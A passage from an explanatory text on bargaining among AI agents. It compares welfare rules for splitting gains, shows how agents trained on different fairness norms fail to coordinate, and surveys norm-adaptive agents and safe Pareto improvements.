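To make unfair demands unprofitable, a defender must first decide which demands are unfair. This is easy in Littman and Stone's game of Chicken, because mutual yielding gives the highest total payoff and splits it evenly. In a less symmetric game, two players can each apply a reasonable standard of fairness, reach different conclusions, and mistake each other for bullies.

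### Four rules for dividing the gains

A welfare function is a rule that ranks joint outcomes and so determines which split is best. Clifton lists four widely discussed welfare functions. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the players' payoffs, $d_1$ and $d_2$ what they get if they fail to agree, and $V_1^*$ and $V_2^*$ the most each could get in any outcome.

| Rule | The efficient outcome it picks |
|---|---|
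| Utilitarian | the one with the highest $V_1 + V_2$ |
| Egalitarian | the one with the highest $\min(V_1 - d_1,\; V_2 - d_2)$ |
| Nash | the one with the highest $(V_1 - d_1)(V_2 - d_2)$ |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the one where $\dfrac{V_1 - d_1}{V_2 - d_2} = \dfrac{V_1^* - d_1}{V_2^* - d_2}$ |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain.

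All four pick mutual yielding in Chicken, but they disagree about the following game, in which two players have to choose the same option.

| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks A** | 3.5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both players get 0 when they fail to agree, the utilitarian rule picks A, which has a total gain of 4.5 against 4 for B. The egalitarian rule picks B, where the smaller gain is 2 rather than 1. The Nash rule also picks B, because the product of the gains is 4 there and 3.5 at A. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule requires player 1 to gain 1.75 times as much as player 2, and neither option does that. B comes closer to the required ratio if we divide player 1's gain by player 2's, but A comes closer if we divide player 2's gain by player 1's.

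If the players can also use a lottery that both of them observe, all four rules give different answers.

| Rule | Chance of A | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0% | 2, 2 |
| Nash | 33% | 2.50, 1.67 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 46% | 2.69, 1.54 |
| Utilitarian | 100% | 3.5, 1 |

All four rules pick efficient outcomes and are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names doesn't change the result. Stastny and colleagues compare them on three further properties, assuming for the Nash rule that lotteries are possible.

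| Property | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling one player's payoffs makes no difference | no | no | yes | yes |
| A third option never reverses the ranking of two others | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Better options never leave a player worse off | no | yes | no | yes |

The first property matters because two players' payoffs often have no common unit. Suppose we measure player 2's payoffs in units a third as large, so that A gives the players 3.5 and 3, and B gives them 2 and 6. The players' situation is the same, but the utilitarian rule now picks B and the egalitarian rule picks A. The third property concerns changes in what is available. In the original units, if A gave player 1 only 2.5, the utilitarian rule would pick B. Raising that payoff to 3.5 switches the choice to A, and player 2 loses a point even though no outcome got worse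 for anyone.

None of the four has every property, so the list isn't enough to decide which one to use. Human behaviour doesn't decide it either. Clifton cites experiments in which people often reached agreements that match neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

Players who agree on a rule can still disagree about $d_1$ and $d_2$. Clifton suggests using either the players' security levels or an estimate of what they would get if they learned independently. In this game the security levels are 1.27 for player 1 and 0.67 for player 2. With these values as $d_1$ and $d_2$, the egalitarian rule picks a lottery with a 24% chance of A instead of B for certain, giving expected payoffs of 2.36 and 1.76.

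### When honest rules clash

If player 1 is a utilitarian and player 2 an egalitarian, player 1 picks A, player 2 picks B, and both get nothing. Each player would have done better if both had followed the other player's rule.

Each player also has a reason to claim to believe in the rule that favours it. If player 2 will accept whichever rule player 1 believes in, player 1 gets 3.5 by claiming to be a utilitarian and 2 by claiming to be an egalitarian. Player 2 has the opposite incentive. Choosing between these two rules therefore has the same payoff table as choosing between A and B, so arguing about fairness hasn't made the game any easier.

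In this game, an honest utilitarian in player 1's position behaves just like Bully. Both always pick A, a lopsided bargain that gives player 1 about 87% of the total gain over the security levels, even though choosing it follows from a respectable rule. A defender that randomly refuses A to deter bullies will therefore refuse the utilitarian as often as it refuses Bully.

Other games can help distinguish a utilitarian player from Bully. If the positions were reversed, so that A gave player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 3.5, a utilitarian would still pick A, while Bully would switch to B.

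Players may also agree on a rule more easily before they know their positions. A player with an even chance of either position averages 2.25 under the utilitarian rule and 2 under the egalitarian one. The utilitarian rule is better for both players if each has more than a 40% chance of being player 1. A player that expects to be in the weaker position most of the time will still object.

Impartiality at least excludes some demands. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with two equilibria, one with payoffs of 15 and 10 and the other with payoffs of 1 and 11. Both are efficient, and the second player prefers the second one. But if we swap the players in the first equilibrium, the payoffs become 10 and 15, which is better for both players than 1 and 11. So an impartial rule that favours efficiency can't choose the second equilibrium. The same test doesn't exclude A or B, since neither is better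 for both players than the other after a swap.

### Agreements that enforce themselves

A shared rule has little effect if either player can ignore it for free. Clifton sketches a framework for agents whose owners bargain before deploying them:

1. The owners agree on a welfare function and compute the pair of policies that maximizes it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from observations.
2. Each agent follows its half of the pair and keeps testing whether the other is doing the same.
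3. If the test fails, the agent switches to a punishment policy.

How an agent tests whether the other agent is keeping to the agreement depends on what it can observe. If it sees everything the other agent sees and does, it can check each action against the agreed policy. If it sees only its own rewards, it can check whether their average has fallen too far below what the agreement should bring. It can also use a trained model that estimates how likely the other agent is to be cooperating.

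The harshest punishment is the folk theorem's threat to hold the other player to its security level forever. Clifton calls this extremely dangerous and suggests more forgiving punishments. Godfather fits the framework, and its targetable pair is the agreement.

The framework assumes that the owners have already agreed on a rule. If they haven't, all three tests will flag an honest egalitarian as a cheat. For example, a utilitarian player 1 expects an egalitarian player 2 to pick A, which would give player 1 an average of 3.5, but player 2 picks B and player 1 averages 0.

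Even after owners agree on a learning algorithm, one of them might want to replace it. In a learning equilibrium, a concept from Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, the learning algorithms are best responses to each other, so neither owner can gain by deploying a different one. This requires more than the algorithms ending up at an equilibrium of the game. Two memoryless Q-learners in Chicken don't meet the requirement, because either owner could earn more by switching to Bully.

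A learning equilibrium doesn't have to be fair. Suppose two identical algorithms first learn the payoffs and then play the utilitarian outcome, punishing any departure. If the owners are patient, neither gains by switching to another algorithm. The same is true of two algorithms that enforce the egalitarian outcome. Both pairs are therefore learning equilibria, but if the owners pick algorithms from different pairs, either owner can end up with nothing.

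### Agents trained on different rules

Stastny and colleagues tested this kind of clash with trained agents. They had in mind two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them and deploy those systems without coordinating. They used four environments:

- the repeated prisoner's dilemma
- the Coin Game, in which two players on a grid collect coins in their own colours. Any coin is worth 1 to whoever takes it, but a player loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour.
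- an asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, in which matching on Bach pays 4 and 1, matching on Stravinsky pays 2 and 2, and a mismatch pays nothing
- an asymmetric Coin Game with two kinds of coin. The players can take a "cooperation" coin only by moving onto it together, and it benefits one of them more. A "disagreement" coin benefits only the player of its colour.

Unlike the first two games, the asymmetric ones have several cooperative outcomes. In the asymmetric Coin Game, a utilitarian pair always takes the cooperation coins, while a pair that dislikes inequality sometimes lets the disadvantaged player take a disagreement coin.

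The researchers trained agents with LOLA, which has no explicit welfare function, and with amTFT, which follows the same plan as Clifton's framework. An amTFT agent learns a cooperative policy that maximizes a chosen welfare function and a punishment policy that minimizes the other player's reward, and it switches to punishment when it detects a deviation. Some amTFT agents used the utilitarian rule, and others used an inequity-averse rule, which subtracts a penalty from the players' total reward for differences between their recent rewards.

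They then compared pairs that had trained together with pairs that had trained separately. Each pair's score was the share of the maximum welfare it achieved, under whichever of the two rules gave the higher share. A pair could therefore score 1 by being perfectly utilitarian or perfectly inequity-averse.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents trained separately usually cooperated. In the asymmetric games, separately trained agents with the same rule did slightly worse than pairs trained together, and agents with different rules did much worse. LOLA agents had the same problem even though they were given no rule. Different training runs of the asymmetric concert game settled on different efficient outcomes, so agents from different runs failed to coordinate when paired.

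The amTFT agents failed in two ways. In the concert game, they didn't treat the other agent's choice as a deviation, so they had no way to respond to it. In the asymmetric Coin Game, they treated some of the other agent's actions as cheating and punished them, even though those actions served an impartial rule.

This is good evidence that incompatible rules cause failures, but it doesn't show how often separate developers would produce them, because the researchers chose the rules to differ. They discarded agents that were trained on the utilitarian rule in the concert game but learned the egalitarian outcome instead.

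### Flexible rules

Stastny and colleagues address this by giving an agent several acceptable rules instead of one. They call such an agent norm-adaptive. Their version, amTFT($\mathcal{W}$), starts with one rule from a set $\mathcal{W}$. If the other player seems to be following a different rule in the set, the agent draws a new rule at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of its rules.

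The table gives the scores in the asymmetric Coin Game for separately trained agents.

| One agent's rules | Other agent: utilitarian | Other agent: inequity-averse | Other agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The pairing that scored 0.12 improved to 0.69 when the inequity-averse agent also accepted the utilitarian rule, and to 0.91 when the utilitarian agent also accepted the inequity-averse rule. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents shared no rule.

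Clashing rules did little harm when the agents swapped positions, with a score of 0.92. This may be because each agent then held the rule that favoured the other, so neither insisted on extra coins and each would have tolerated the other doing so.

Flexibility also makes an agent exploitable. Suppose that in the game with options A and B, a flexible player accepts both the utilitarian and the egalitarian rule and draws one at random after each mismatch. Players who share at least one rule but start with different ones mismatch for only about two rounds on average. Ignoring those rounds, they average the following payoffs.

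| | Player 2 accepts only the egalitarian rule | Player 2 is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts only the utilitarian rule** | 0, 0 | 3.5, 1 |
| **Player 1 is flexible** | 2, 2 | 2.75, 1.5 |

Each player does best to be rigid if the other is flexible, and flexible if the other is rigid. Choosing how flexible to be is therefore another game of Chicken, much like the choice between Bully and a follower. Stastny and colleagues write that adding rules to one agent's set leaves neither player worse off. In this example, that holds when the partner has a single rule, but when the partner is also flexible, player 1 loses 0.75 a round by being flexible.

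They also show that the problem isn't limited to their algorithm. Suppose each player uses its part of an equilibrium that maximizes its favourite rule. In the same game, player 1 gets 2 in the egalitarian equilibrium, so it can't average more than 2 when the rules clash. If it could, it would gain by departing from the egalitarian equilibrium, which then wouldn't be an equilibrium. By the same argument, player 2 can't average more than 1. The best they can do is 2 and 1, for example by matching on A in 40% of rounds and on B in 30% and failing to match in the rest. A strategy that does better against clashing rules can't be part of an equilibrium, so some partner can exploit it.

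Without special care, two players that both punish forever will eventually treat each other as cheats, and neither will get more than its security level from then on.

The agents' task in these experiments was easier than real bargaining. People had written the short list of rules, and each agent knew the other's rewards exactly, whereas real owners may misstate what they want. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss the principles behind the rules, but agents could also disagree about how to settle that discussion.

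### Making failed bargaining less costly

Players who can't agree on what is fair may still agree to make their disagreement less destructive. Clifton describes an example from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries dispute a territory worth $d$. The first would win a war with probability $p$, and the war would cost each side $c$. On average, fighting gives them $pd - c$ and $(1-p)d - c$. If both trust a simulation of the war, they can use its outcome to decide who gets the territory, which gives them $pd$ and $(1-p)d$ on average. Each saves $c$, and neither has to admit that the other's claim is just.

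*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies this idea for players who let representatives play for them. By default, each player tells its representative to play the game as well as it can. The players could instead jointly tell the representatives to consider only some of the strategies and to value outcomes differently from how the players do. The new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if they never leave a player worse off than the default would have, and sometimes leave a player better off. The players don't have to estimate how the representatives will play to get this guarantee.

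The game of Chicken shows why the representatives need different values from the people they represent. Suppose the owners of two self-driving cars fit brakes that stop both cars just before a crash, which raises each owner's payoff when both go straight from 1 to 1.4. If the cars know this, they have less reason to yield. In the equilibrium where both randomize, each car goes straight five times in six instead of half the time, and each owner's average payoff falls from 2.25 to 1.75. The owners can prevent this by telling the cars to value an emergency stop at 1, the same as a crash. The cars then face the same payoffs as before. If they also behave as before, each owner gains 0.4 whenever the cars would have crashed and loses nothing otherwise.

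The method depends on that last "if", a link between the outcomes of two games that Oesterheld and Conitzer call an outcome correspondence. They prove that finding safe improvements is NP-complete under some specific assumptions about the representatives, so a fast general method is unlikely. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) applies similar reasoning to someone who chooses which game a group of agents will play. If the games have several equilibria, it's unclear which game is better, but the chooser can sometimes use assumptions about outcome correspondence to rank two games without predicting the equilibrium in either.

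DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask whether players who do have beliefs about each other would want such improvements. Each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before acting. In their example, two assistants are scheduling a meeting for their owners. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants fail to agree, both owners get nothing. If each owner expects the other to give way, each submits a program that accepts only that owner's favourite slot, and no meeting takes place.

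The owners can avoid this with programs that renegotiate:

1. The program checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default strategy.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both played their defaults.
3. If both programs name the same improvement on that outcome, they play it. Otherwise they play their defaults.

If both assistants name the third slot as the replacement for a failed meeting, each owner gets 1 instead of 0.

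DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that being willing to renegotiate doesn't weaken an owner's position if the owner is certain that others won't punish it for renegotiating. The owners still have to agree on which improvement to make, which could restart the original argument. In an extended version, each program therefore announces a set of acceptable improvements, which can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap.

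Under similar assumptions, every player is willing to use a program that guarantees each player at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the game with options A and B, this minimum is 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. Player 1 risks nothing by letting player 2 have 1, since no efficient outcome gives player 2 less. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that nothing above this minimum is guaranteed, because players can hold beliefs under which they never get more.

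The proofs also assume that each program can read the other's code precisely and that everyone knows all the payoffs. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave relaxing these assumptions to later work.

Another difficulty is that players may demand more once failing to agree does them less harm. In Chicken, every efficient outcome gives each player at least 1.5, so two Bullies that renegotiated would get at least 1.5 each instead of 1. If they got exactly 1.5, a memoryless Q-learner, which averages 1.475 against Bully, would do worse than a Bully even in a population full of Bullies. The mixed population of Bullies and followers described earlier, which averages 1.81, would then turn into one made up only of Bullies, averaging 1.5. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it takes the players' beliefs about each other as given and doesn't model how their demands change as renegotiation becomes common.
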